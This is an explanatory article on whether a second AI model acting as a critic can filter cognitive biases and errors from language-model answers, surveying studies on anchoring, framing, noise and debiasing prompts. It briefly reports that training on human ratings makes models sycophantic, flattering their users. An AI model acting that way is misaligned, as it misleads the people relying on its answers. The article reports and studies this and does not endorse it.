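# Using a second AI model to filter biases and errors from AI outputs: how large are the gains?

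## What is the proposal, and what would count as a large gain?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make mistakes, and their wrong answers tend to read as fluently as their right ones. One remedy is to have a second model check each answer before anyone relies on it. The generator produces the answer, code, plan or proof, and the critic reads it and reports errors. The critic can be a different model (cross-model critique) or the same model, usually in a fresh session (self-critique). A critic that outputs only a verdict (accept or reject) or a score is called a verifier.

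Suppose someone asks a model how much paint a bedroom needs. The walls measure 40 square metres, the room needs two coats, and a litre covers 10 square metres, so the correct answer is 8 litres. The asker also mentions that their brother used 30 litres on his house. The generator replies "12 litres", and its working includes a generous allowance for waste. The critic receives the question, the reply, and an instruction to look for errors and for anything that might have biased the answer. It reports that the allowance has no basis in the question and that the brother's house is irrelevant. The pipeline can then keep the answer, send it back to the generator for revision, or discard it and ask for a new one.

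The brother's 30 litres produced a cognitive bias, which is a systematic shift in judgement caused by something that should not matter. Noise is error that varies from one attempt to the next and has no consistent direction. For example, the generator might leave out the second coat in one attempt and include the ceiling in the next. If a model's answers are too high by *b* on average and scatter around that average with standard deviation *σ*, the average of *n* independent attempts has an expected squared error of *b*² + *σ*²/*n*. With a bias of 3 litres and a scatter of 2, a single answer has an expected squared error of 13, and the average of sixteen answers still has one of 9.25, because averaging removes nearly all the noise but none of the bias. Averaging is therefore a simple alternative to a critic that only removes noise, but it cannot replace a critic that removes bias.

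Psychologists learned to measure such biases in people long before anyone tested software for them. The Robert Penn Warren Center at Vanderbilt University describes a 1981 experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people about a disease likely to kill 600 people and offered two programmes against it. One group read how many people each programme would save, and the other read how many would die. Both groups chose between the same two programmes, but they favoured different ones. Many language models appear to show humanlike biases in the same experiments.

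Two numbers describe how good a critic is. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. If 70 of 100 answers are right, a critic with a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% rejects 18 of the 30 wrong answers and 7 of the 70 right ones. The 12 wrong answers that it accepts are called shared errors, because both the generator and the critic got them wrong. The 7 right answers that it rejects go back for revision and may come out worse. Adding a critic can help only if checking is easier for a model than answering. A model's generation–verification gap is how much better it is at judging answers than at producing them.

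### Herd's scripted review

The idea of aiming such a review at cognitive bias came up incidentally in a discussion of human biases on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI. On 1 December 2024, a user named abstractapplic opened a thread there titled *Which biases are most important to overcome*. Seth Herd, who had spent four years studying the brain basis of cognitive biases on a programme funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, answered with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes, and motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what is comfortable. He treats the two as nearly the same.

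Herd gave two mechanisms. The first is that evidence for a favoured belief comes to mind more easily because the associations are stronger. The second, which he thinks is more powerful, is that when a person dimly senses that a line of thought could end in admitting a mistake and reworking many related beliefs, their attention shifts elsewhere. The only cure he knew of was learning to enjoy being wrong.

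Another reader asked how to design an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks on its own, here for months at a time) to be immune to this bias. Herd said he had not thought about it before, but he expected language-model agents to have a milder form of the bias than people do. They have no pride or shame to protect, but they learn from text written by people who do. Training on human ratings adds another distortion, called sycophancy. The model leans towards whatever the raters liked, so it flatters its user where a person would flatter himself.

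His correction is a script around the model:

- Before the agent settles on a decision or adopts a new belief, an extra call, perhaps to a separate model, judges whether the matter is important enough to review.
- If it is, further calls go looking for evidence and arguments against the favoured conclusion, since the damage comes mostly from having looked harder at one side.
- The agent then weighs the two sides again and adjusts.

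Herd had already proposed an internal review of this kind to keep agents' actions safe and ethical, and the same review could also be used for debiasing. He acknowledged that even the first call adds a small overhead to every decision, and that the full review takes so much computation that he would reserve it for important answers. No one knows how far to correct, either. A model can't measure how biased it was on a given question, so the review may overcorrect, and Herd expected at most a system that is less biased on average.

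### The questioner's objections

The reader first pointed out that people can use the same trick by taping a note to their desk, reminding them to spend ten minutes on the evidence against their view. Such notes help only modestly, so why should an agent do better?

Herd replied that the check can be programmed in, so that it runs whether or not anyone feels like doing it. People have to care enough to build the habit, and they mostly don't, because sharing the beliefs of their friends and family serves them well and spending ten minutes on counter-evidence is a waste of time when the question will never affect their lives.

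That deals with forgetting and laziness, but it does less about a review that is itself biased, and Herd's own account of the research on people gives some reason to worry about this. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, he describes a 2006 experiment by Taber and Lodge, who asked participants to set their feelings aside and judge political arguments objectively. Participants with strong beliefs and more knowledge of the subject still showed bias of 30 to 40% when they had longer to respond. They spent 25 to 50% longer on the arguments they disliked, and most of the extra thinking went into disparaging them. Raters counted six or more disparaging thoughts per unwelcome argument, and only about half a thought that strengthened the opposing case. Herd's script sets a specific task, finding the case against, rather than just asking for objectivity, and a model may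 lack the feelings that interfere with this task in people. Only measurement can show whether a model does it well.

After Herd's reply, the questioner accepted that such a review would probably reduce bias somewhat, but raised a second difficulty, about training. Developers will presumably train the whole system, including the script, on how well it performs. If the anti-bias step lowers performance, training will discourage it. If the step improves performance, training should already have taught the model some version of it, so the script adds little.

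Herd doubted that developers would train the whole system end to end, because long tasks make such training expensive. He expected them to train the model's step-by-step reasoning and script the outer loop that organises plans and tasks. A check that runs only on important decisions should also reduce performance only slightly. The questioner replied that r1 and QwQ, two early reasoning models Herd had cited as encouraging examples, presumably got their abilities from a great deal of end-to-end training.

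The objection is strong where answers can be scored as right or wrong during training, as in mathematics and much of programming, and later evidence shows that models do learn critique skills in training. It is weaker where the training signal is a person's approval, because a habit of looking for the case against the user's opinion may never be rewarded. If training does absorb the check, the single model improves and a separate critic has less to add, so a pipeline that helped one generation of models may do nothing for the next.

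### From bias to metacognition

By February 2026 Herd had made a broader case in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as noticing that an answer needs a second look, tracking what is still uncertain, or making the best case against a favoured conclusion. People use these skills so automatically that they hardly notice. Herd hypothesises that a lack of them explains much of why language models do very well on some tasks and very badly on others. If he is right, better error-catching would improve general capability. Herd sees that as a danger as well as a benefit, because it would also speed progress towards AI that improves itself. He published anyway because he judged that fewer plausible-sounding errors ("slop") would help researchers to make AI safe.

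Herd's main evidence is a November 2025 study by Kargupta and colleagues, who compared people thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. People spent a much larger share of their effort on managing their thinking. The models could do this too, but often didn't unless prompted, and they re-checked claims they had already verified. Herd takes this to mean that models could improve with little effort. But the study also shows that scripting the missing skill is risky. When the researchers prompted models to use the kind of thinking that most helped on a given task, results improved substantially on some problems and for some models, but got worse almost as often. The prompting tended to hurt weaker models more. The researchers did not try it on DeepSeek R1, the strongest model in their set, and Herd thought it likely that newer models already had somewhat better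 habits.

Other work he cites bears more directly on critics. The Double-Checker project found that reasoning models often fail to write informative critiques of their own work and repeat the same error, but that a modest amount of training on critiques produced large gains in difficult mathematics. Another group had a model repeatedly criticise its last attempt and try again, then took a vote among the final few answers. This solved some problems that a majority vote over separate attempts did not, but it used up to millions of tokens (word fragments) on a single problem. Herd concedes that published studies don't help much in predicting whether such methods will beat building larger models. He thinks they will probably add something, but he doesn't estimate how much.

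### Three claims of different size

Without a figure for the size of the gains, readers can interpret the proposal in at least three ways, each of which needs its own measure. The weakest claim is that review removes some errors. A stronger one is that review yields gains as large as switching to a more capable model would. The strongest, which goes beyond anything Herd argues, is that repeated review raises capability without limit.

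The claim that review removes errors should be tested by comparing the accuracy of the pipeline and its alternative when both can use the same amount of computation. Producing an answer, a critique and a revision takes roughly as much computation as producing three answers, so the fair comparison is with a vote among three answers. Suppose the generator alone scores 60%, the vote 66% and the pipeline 67%. In a before-and-after test, the critic would appear to add seven points, but voting gains six of those without a critic.

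The pipeline matches the gain from a stronger model if it closes the whole gap between the generator and that model. If *G* is the generator's score, *S* the stronger model's and *P* the pipeline's, the share of the gap closed is (*P* − *G*)/(*S* − *G*). With a stronger model at 80%, the pipeline in the example closes 7 of 20 points, or 35%. That is worth having where mistakes have serious consequences, but the critic would be a substitute for a better model only if the share were close to 100%. The share is misleading in two situations. When both models score near 100% on a test, the gap is so small that chance can change the share a lot. And if the critic is the stronger model, the pipeline has to beat *S*, because the user could have asked that model directly.

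If the gains are claimed to have no limit, they need a measure with no top score, and the natural one is the length of task that a system can complete. On this measure, small improvements in accuracy make a large difference. If each step of a task goes wrong with probability *e*, and any uncorrected error ruins the task, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1% per step, the system has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. A critic that catches half the errors and gets them fixed raises that to 138 steps, though accuracy on a single step rises only from 99% to 99.5%. Herd reasons in the same way about bias in people. It enters at about five stages of thinking, from choosing which evidence to read to remembering it later, and a tilt of around 10% at each stage would compound to about 60% if the stages multiplied.

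Suppose one step in 500 contains a shared error, which the critic accepts however many times it reviews the step. By the same arithmetic, the longest task the system has a 50% chance of completing correctly is about 346 steps, no matter how many reviews are added. Capability can grow without limit only if shared errors disappear or something keeps reducing them from one round to the next.

A 2007 post on Econlib, an economics website, makes a simple version of the optimistic argument. Someone who makes many biased guesses, and is told after each whether it was warmer or colder, may end up closer to the truth than someone who makes a single unbiased guess. Further guesses may not help, however, if confirmation bias leads the guesser to hear "colder" as "warmer". The feedback in this game is accurate, so the only risk is that the guesser misinterprets it. In a pipeline of models, the feedback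 comes from a critic model, which will wrongly report "warmer" every time it shares the first model's error.

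## How much of language models' error is cognitive bias?

A filter for cognitive bias can remove only the errors that cognitive bias causes, so its value depends on what share of all errors they make up. Experiments borrowed from psychology show that language models have biases, although often not the ones people have. In other experiments that split models' errors into a systematic part and a noisy part, the noisy part is often larger on hard problems.

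### How researchers measure a bias

The standard test for cognitive bias uses pairs of prompts that differ only in one irrelevant feature. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) gives an example for anchoring, in which a number mentioned earlier pulls a later estimate toward it. The control prompt describes a business decision and asks which allocation level to choose. The treatment prompt adds an earlier question, which asks whether the reader intends to allocate more than 74%. The prompts are otherwise identical, so a consistent difference between the two sets of answers must come from the added number.

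The size of the shift becomes the score. If the answers lie on a scale with *n* options, and average *μ_C* for the control prompt and *μ_T* for the treatment prompt, the score is

*s* = *k*(*μ_T* − *μ_C*)/(*n* − 1)

The factor *k* is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means a shift in the same direction as people's answers. On an 11-point scale, a shift from 5 to 7 in that direction scores 0.2. A model that ignores the irrelevant feature scores 0. Because the score isn't based on a correct answer, it can be used for the many questions of judgement that don't have one, but it isn't an error rate.

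In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 30,000 such tests covering 30 biases, and found every bias in at least some of the 20 models they tried. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) instead wrote scenarios that invite one of eight biases and counted how often 45 models gave the biased answer. Across 2.8 million responses, the average rate ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%.

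Those percentages don't measure the share of models' errors that bias causes, because Knipper and colleagues deliberately scored bias separately from correctness. They also don't show how often bias arises in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke it. Their method has no control prompt, so it can't subtract the answers a model would give without the biasing wording. In one example, a player can take 100 coins for certain or a gamble worth 150 on average, and taking the certain coins counts as biased. A model might prefer the certain coins for reasons unrelated to how the offer mentions a loss.

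### Biases that run the wrong way

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) used the paired method to test whether models that reason for longer are less biased. Kraishan gave 30 short decision scenarios from the Malberg benchmark, five for each of six biases, to seven models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Within each family, he compared a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, with a model that does not. For GPT-5.1, the comparison was the same model with its reasoning switched off. He sampled every combination of model, scenario and setting ten times, for 12,350 calls in all.

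| Bias | The pattern in people | Mean score | Result in the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimates move towards a number mentioned earlier | +0.163 | Human direction in all seven |
| Framing | Choices change with the wording of gains and losses | −0.336 | Reliably reversed |
| Loss aversion | A loss weighs more than an equal gain | −0.586 | Opposite direction in all seven, but scenarios vary widely |
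| Confirmation | Favoured beliefs get an easier test | −0.139 | Opposite direction in all seven, not reliable across scenarios |
| Escalation of commitment | Past investment keeps a failing plan alive | −0.070 | Opposite direction in all seven, not reliable across scenarios |
| Availability | Events that come to mind easily seem likelier | −0.035 | No clear effect |

Of the six biases, only anchoring ran in the same direction as in humans. The effect was strong, with a mean score 1.89 times the standard deviation (*d* = 1.89). Four of the other five leaned the opposite way in every model. With five scenarios per bias, Kraishan could firmly establish the reversal only for framing.

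Reasoning did not reduce bias. In all four families the reasoning model was slightly more biased than its comparison, by 0.031 on average, but the 95% interval runs from −0.010 to +0.074, so the difference may be chance. Kraishan also set limits of up to 8,192 tokens on the reasoning and recorded how many tokens each model used. Claude averaged 620 at the highest limit, GPT-5.1 used about 118 at every limit above zero, and the other two often overran the lowest limit. No model's range went far beyond 3,400 tokens, and within these ranges no model became reliably less biased as it reasoned for longer. Telling the models to restate the numbers in the prompt reduced anchoring slightly more than any amount of extra reasoning did.

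*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reviews other results on anchoring, which conflict. One group found less anchoring in larger models and reasoning models, while another found that stronger GPT models still anchored when told to ignore the number. Kraishan's models are also older and mostly smaller than the best available when he published, so his scores may not carry over to newer models. But the possibility of a reversed bias is a serious problem for any critic that uses a list of human biases.

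Suppose such a critic reviews an answer to a question framed in terms of losses. People take more risks under that frame, so the critic recommends a more cautious answer. But a score of −0.336 on an 11-point scale means that the frame has already pushed the model about 3.4 steps towards caution. Moving the answer two more steps in that direction would leave it about 5.4 steps from the control answer. Kraishan therefore calls the catalogue of human biases the wrong checklist for auditing these systems, and recommends measuring each bias in each model, in both directions.

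He suggests that training on human preferences may have pushed models past neutral, though he did not test this. His reading of loss aversion is also uncertain, because a model that simply chose the option with the highest average payoff would produce the same reversal. If that is what happened, the critic would have nothing to correct.

### Where the biases come from

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict large amounts of text, and in fine-tuning it learns from examples of instructions and good responses. Itzhak and colleagues investigated which stage gives a model its biases. They used two models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which showed opposite tendencies on some biases after their original fine-tuning. One of these biases is people's tendency to accept an argument as valid because they believe its conclusion. On one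 test of it, fine-tuning raised T5's score from −0.03 to 0.50 and lowered OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on both its own dataset and the other model's, three times each with different random seeds, and measured 32 biases in every resulting model. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data, which suggests that the biases come more from pretraining. The silhouette score, which measures how well separated groups are and has a maximum of 1, was 0.104 when the models were grouped by pretraining, 0.028 when they were grouped by fine-tuning data, and 0.014 for random groups. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

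Even 0.104 is a weak separation, and these are small, old models. Fine-tuning also clearly affects the size of a bias, since both models scored close to zero on the belief test before fine-tuning. Pretraining seems to determine the direction in which a bias will develop. A critic fine-tuned from the same pretrained model as the generator is therefore likely to be biased in the same direction.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey, adds two causes of cognitive bias. Most language models process text strictly from left to right, which can make them sensitive to the order of information regardless of what their training text contained. Training on human ratings can also strengthen biases that the raters hold. The survey lists cognitive bias as one of many classes of failure, including losing track of earlier information, failing to infer an abstract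 rule, and misjudging what another person believes.

### Bias and noise in the total error

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, found that models' faulty reasoning often did not match human biases. The models miscalculated, broke rules of logic or got facts wrong, and their responses to the same task varied considerably between attempts.

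The formula given earlier for averaged answers comes from a short derivation. Let *t* be the correct answer, *X* the model's answer on a given attempt, and *m* the average of its answers over many attempts. The error *X* − *t* is the sum of (*X* − *m*) and (*m* − *t*). Squaring that sum and averaging over attempts makes the cross term vanish, because *X* − *m* averages zero, and leaves

expected squared error = (*m* − *t*)² + variance of *X* = bias² + variance

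The bias in this formula is statistical bias, the distance between the average answer and the truth. Cognitive bias is only one possible cause of it. Suppose that, for the bedroom that needs 8 litres of paint, a model's answers average 11 litres when the asker mentions the brother's house and 9 litres otherwise. The statistical bias when the asker mentions the house is 3 litres. That irrelevant remark accounts for 2 of them, and the other might come from an outdated figure for how far paint spreads. A critic that removes only the effect of the remark would leave a bias of 1 litre.

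Removing a cognitive bias can also increase error. If the correct answer is 8 litres and the model would otherwise have answered 6, a remark that pulls its answer up to 8 makes it correct, and removing the remark's influence makes it wrong again. If one user mentions 30 litres and another mentions 3, anchoring produces errors in both directions, which look like noise when averaged over users.

How much a bias filter can reduce error depends on how much of the error is statistical bias and how much is noise. Suppose a model's expected squared error is 100, of which 30 is bias squared and 70 is variance (noise). The typical error, the square root of the total, is 10. Removing all the statistical bias would reduce it to about 8.4. If cognitive bias accounts for only half of the distance between the average answer and the truth, removing it would cut the squared bias from 30 to 7.5 and the typical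 error to about 8.8. Removing all the noise instead would cut the typical error to about 5.5.

### What share is noise?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this split in real models. They define a model's error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, which ranges from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when every error is noise. For multiple-choice questions, where answers have no numerical distance from the truth, they used an equivalent formula based on the probability the model gives each option.

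The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software, checked by automatic tests (SWE-bench), and questions about AI safety. On all of them, the noise share was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each science question and software task into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had a clearly higher noise share, though its accuracy was about the same.

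In the Qwen3 family, which runs up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the noise share stayed level or rose, although that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a step-by-step search for the lowest point of a mathematical function. In those models, bias fell much faster than variance as size increased.

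If this pattern holds for stronger models, a bias filter has a smaller share of the error to remove on the problems where people most want help. Averaging several attempts works better on those problems because it reduces variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of up to 32 attempts by o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while bias did not change. They expect other kinds of error correction to reduce variance too, so a critic that looks for errors of every kind might also help. Such a critic may be most useful for agents that act in the world, since they often can't undo an action and try again.

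*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* criticises their measure for giving variance's share of the error without the size of the error. A model with tiny variance and even smaller bias counts as highly incoherent, while a rock counts as perfectly coherent because its behaviour never varies. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the raw data in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* and found that larger models are more consistent on most conventional measures, the opposite of the original trend.

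Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as noise. If the formula treats each answer as either right or wrong, a model that answers a question correctly 19 times out of 20 has no bias on that question, because its most common answer is right, and all of its error is noise. A model that gives the same wrong answer all 20 times has no noise. A model's noise share can therefore rise as the model improves, which makes it a doubtful measure of how erratic the model is. The distinction is still useful for judging critics, because a vote among several attempts corrects occasional errors but not repeated ones.

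A model's answers may also vary because of the question. Graham and colleagues point to ambiguous wording and to choices where the model has no preference. They wrote 175 questions designed to avoid both, asked each one 20 times, and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took an average of about 1.06 positions per question and, depending on the model, gave a single consistent position on 71% to 94% of the questions. The study tested consistency rather than accuracy, and many of the questions concern values or the model itself. Still, when a model this consistent is wrong, it will usually make the same mistake if asked again.

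### Are the biases mistakes?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Cognitive bias in large language models* that some alleged biases are reasonable responses to the evidence. A second model that corrected them would discard useful information.

Thorstad's simplest case is a study in which two researchers trained GPT-3 on descriptions of drug pairs, 85.2% of which did not interact. They then replaced all the medical terms with "N/A" and asked the model to classify the pairs under one of five labels. They held that an unbiased model would choose each label 20% of the time, and called GPT-3's preference for "no interaction" availability bias. Thorstad replies that someone who knows nothing about a pair except that most pairs don't interact should guess that it doesn't. After training on the full dataset, the model chose that label about 72% of the time, so if anything it relied too little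 on what it had learned.

Another case is a card puzzle in which four cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and the task is to test the rule that a card with an ace on one side has a two on the other. The logical answer is to turn the ace and the seven, because only those cards could break the rule. Fewer than a tenth of people do this, and many choose the ace and the two. The language model Chinchilla also did poorly by the logical standard, and often turned the two. On one influential account, people treat the rule as a claim about probability. If aces and twos are both rare, turning the ace and the two gives the most information about whether they go together. Thorstad argues that anyone who accepts this defence for people should accept it for models. Chinchilla also moved towards the logical answer after a little training on it, which suggests that it could follow either reading.

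His third case is anchoring in programming. When researchers placed a tempting but wrong partial solution before a programming problem, two code-writing models often copied parts of it and got the problem wrong more often. Thorstad objects that the partial solution was relevant, since it closely resembled a correct one, and that it is reasonable for models trained on mostly helpful prompts to rely on their prompts. Using an anchor is a bias only if the model gives it too much weight, which the experiment did not show.

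The same objection applies to the 74% in the allocation test, which a reader could reasonably take as a hint. Jhang's design, used on late-2026 models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, can separate the two possibilities. It presents the same numbers once as the output of a random-number generator and once as figures from a reliable source. The high anchor is 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor is the true value divided by 1.5. The anchoring index is

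[ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

An index of 0 means the number had no effect on the model's estimate, and 1 means the estimate moved as much as the number did. A high index can be reasonable for the reliable source, but the index should be near 0 for the random numbers.

In a 2024 summary of an earlier version, *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Thorstad accepted that models show undesirable framing effects on the disease problem. His defence of models on other biases also matters less to users than to philosophers. Copying flawed code may be a reasonable response to a misleading prompt, but the program still fails, so a critic that notices the flaw is useful whether or not the first model was irrational. His argument is strongest against critics that flag any use of a number or example in the prompt as anchoring.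 A house's listing price, for example, affects what buyers will pay, and should, because it carries information about the house's value.

### What the model does not know

Thorstad also suggests that if limited data or computing power produces the biased behaviour, easing those limits may improve performance more than correcting the bias would. This matters for anchoring because, as Jhang notes, a model that knows the exact answer can reasonably ignore any anchor, reliable or not. Similarly, when Knipper and colleagues added true background information to their scenarios, the more detailed prompts reduced most of the biases, including availability bias by up to 14.9%. However, the added detail worsened the tendency to blame people's behaviour on their character rather than their circumstances.

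Ignorance also causes errors, even when there is no irrelevant feature to remove. Science and general-knowledge tests such as GPQA and MMLU aren't designed to include anchors or misleading frames, so much of the consistent error on them probably comes from missing or mistaken knowledge. Suppose a model has to estimate the population of a town that barely appears in its training text, and the user has just mentioned a city of two million. A critic can flag the city as irrelevant, and the generator can try again without it. The second estimate will no longer lean towards two million, but the generator still lacks the town's population. To get that right, it needs a census table, a search engine or a critic that has the figure.

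## What happens to accuracy when biases are targeted directly?

Many of the questions that researchers use to measure cognitive bias have no correct answer, so they can't be used to measure how much removing a bias improves accuracy. That requires a task in which the bias leads the model to wrong answers. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts one from psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 experiment on confirmation bias in people.

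### The hidden-rule game

Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other sets of three. An experimenter told them whether each set fitted. Suppose a player suspects that the numbers must go up by two, and tries 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both sets fit, and the player grows more confident. But the rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so no test that fits this player's guess can reveal the mistake. Trying 1, 2, 10 would reveal it, because those numbers break the guess but fit the rule. Only six people were right the first time they announced a rule, although 21 found it in the end.

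In the version for language models, a game lasts up to 45 rounds. In each round, the model gives its current guess at the rule, proposes three numbers, and gets correct feedback on whether they fit the rule. Several rules fit the starting numbers, so the model can't determine the hidden rule from them alone. For example, if the starting numbers are −9, 55, −71, the rule could be that all three are odd, that the largest is in the middle, that they mix positive and negative, or that they include a multiple of three.

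The researchers measured confirmation bias as Wason did, with the ratio

I:C = (tests that break the model's current guess) / (tests that fit it)

A model that runs 30 tests, 6 that don't fit its own guess and 24 that do, scores 6/24, or 0.25. A low ratio suggests confirmation bias but doesn't prove it, because a test that fits the guess can still refute it if the guess is broader than the true rule. Jhaveri and colleagues kept the measure because most of their hidden rules are broad.

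They then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed to help people with this game. With Think-in-Opposites, the model has to pick one property of its last three numbers and propose numbers with the opposite property. With Dual-Goal, it has to find two rules at once, called DAX and MED, where MED covers everything DAX excludes. The model then gets the answer "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no", so a set of numbers that fails one rule is an example of the other.

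| Model | Original instructions | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 36% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 48% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% | 46% | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 61% | 60% |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 78% | 78% |
| Average of these six reasoning models | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Average of five models without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

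The reasoning models' discovery rate rose from 42% to 56%, averaged over the two prompts. The models without reasoning gained little from Think-in-Opposites, and Dual-Goal lowered the success rate of three of the five.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the test, gained only five points, or about four more games out of 80. That is less than a fifth of the games it had been losing, whereas Think-in-Opposites turned about a third of Qwen3-32B's losses into wins. Gemini also had less bias to remove, with a ratio of 0.66 before any help, compared with 0.14 to 0.36 for the other reasoning models. If stronger models already test their guesses better, such prompts will help them less.

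Less confirmation bias can't explain all of the improvement. With Think-in-Opposites, the share of rules QwQ-32B found rose nine percentage points, but its ratio barely moved, from 0.36 to 0.37. Switching on Qwen3-32B's reasoning raised its success from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, a sign of more bias. Extra computation may also have helped. Qwen3-8B wrote 58% more tokens per turn with Think-in-Opposites and nearly twice as many with Dual-Goal, and the study did not include an equal-compute comparison. But QwQ-32B improved with Think-in-Opposites while writing 17% fewer tokens.

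The game is also easier than most real tasks because its feedback is always correct, so the prompts only have to get the model to seek better evidence. A critic reviewing a business forecast or a medical opinion usually has no such reliable feedback.

### Training the habit in

The researchers next recorded the tests that Qwen3 models proposed under the Think-in-Opposites prompt in 1,600 games, which gave 72,000 examples. They then fine-tuned models to propose the same tests when given only the original instructions. The fine-tuned models did about as well as the prompted ones. When the 8-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on the 32-billion-parameter model's tests, its success rate almost tripled. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 2% at most.

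The habit partly carried over to a different puzzle, in which the model puts objects on a machine to find out which ones switch it on. Models trained on the number game did better than untrained ones, but worse than models given a Think-in-Opposites prompt written for the new puzzle. That prompt raised Qwen3-32B from 57% to 86%, but QwQ-32B only from 80% to 82%.

A further test used two sets of hard competition math problems. Whenever a model got a problem wrong, the researchers told it so and let it try again, up to five times.

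| Model and test | Solved without the training | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 33% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B, Beyond AIME | 30% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 73% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B, Beyond AIME | 52% | 54% |

Only the smaller model's gains were statistically significant, and even those depended on using an answer key to decide when the model should try again. In a pipeline, the critic would have to make that decision, and it would sometimes be wrong. The training results also support the objection by Herd's questioner that a separate check adds little once the model has been trained to do the check itself.

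### Cleaning the question

Another way to target biases is to remove their cause before the model answers. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, call their version self-adaptive cognitive debiasing. One model carries out every step:

1. **Detect.** The model splits the prompt into sentences and judges whether each might bias the decision. If none does, it goes straight to answering.
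2. **Name.** It identifies the kind of bias in the suspect sentences and gives its reasons.
3. **Rewrite.** It rewrites the prompt to remove the bias while keeping the task.
4. **Repeat.** It checks the new prompt in the same way, and answers once it finds no more bias.

Given the question about painting a bedroom, the method should delete the remark about the brother's house before the model makes any estimate.

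The researchers tested it on statements about monetary policy, yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, and legal questions. They added up to three misleading sentences to each prompt: that 70% of the questions had a particular answer, that most people chose that answer, and that wrongly choosing the alternative would be severely punished. All three pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

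The table gives GPT-4o's average accuracy across four settings, one for each planted sentence and one with all three together. Each setting had 100 questions.

| Method | Finance | Healthcare | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the prompt as given | 61.5% | 32.3% | 50.0% |
| Debate among three agents | 61.0% | 31.3% | 56.3% |
| Add a warning about cognitive bias | 72.0% | 43.3% | 64.3% |
| Rewrite the prompt once | 92.5% | 86.8% | 90.8% |
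| Detect, name, rewrite, repeat | 95.0% | 89.8% | 94.0% |

Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 95.0%, but the researchers had lowered the starting score by planting sentences in the prompts. With all three planted sentences in the healthcare prompts, GPT-4o got none of the 100 questions right, whereas random guessing would have got about half. The method therefore recovers accuracy that the planted sentences had taken away. Lyu and colleagues report no score for the same questions without those sentences, so we can't tell whether 95.0% is below, equal to or above GPT-4o's normal accuracy.

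Most of the recovery came from the simplest step, asking the model to rewrite the prompt once. This gained GPT-4o 31 points on the finance task, and the full procedure added another 2.5. The extra steps mattered more for weaker models. GPT-3.5 averaged 62.0% on finance with a single rewrite and 85.3% with the full procedure. Nearly all of that difference came from two of the four settings. When the only planted sentence was the one about what most people chose, GPT-3.5 scored 36.8% with a single rewrite and 86.0% with the full procedure. With all three sentences, it scored 45.6% and 84.8%. In one example with all three, the single rewrite included an instruction not to fear punishment but still mentioned what most people believed. Repetition soon brought smaller gains, with GPT-3.5 gaining 26.9 points on the finance task in the first round and 9.0 in all later rounds combined.

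These models, which also include two versions of Llama 3.1, date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may be better at ignoring such blunt hints, which would leave less accuracy to recover.

The method could also remove useful information. If 70% of similar questions have the same answer, someone who is unsure should lean towards it, as Thorstad argues in his defence of GPT-3's guesses about drug pairs. The planted figure was harmful only because it was misleading. In ordinary use, a model that deletes every such sentence will sometimes delete a true base rate. The experiment had no questions on which that would have lowered the score.

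### Instructions that backfire

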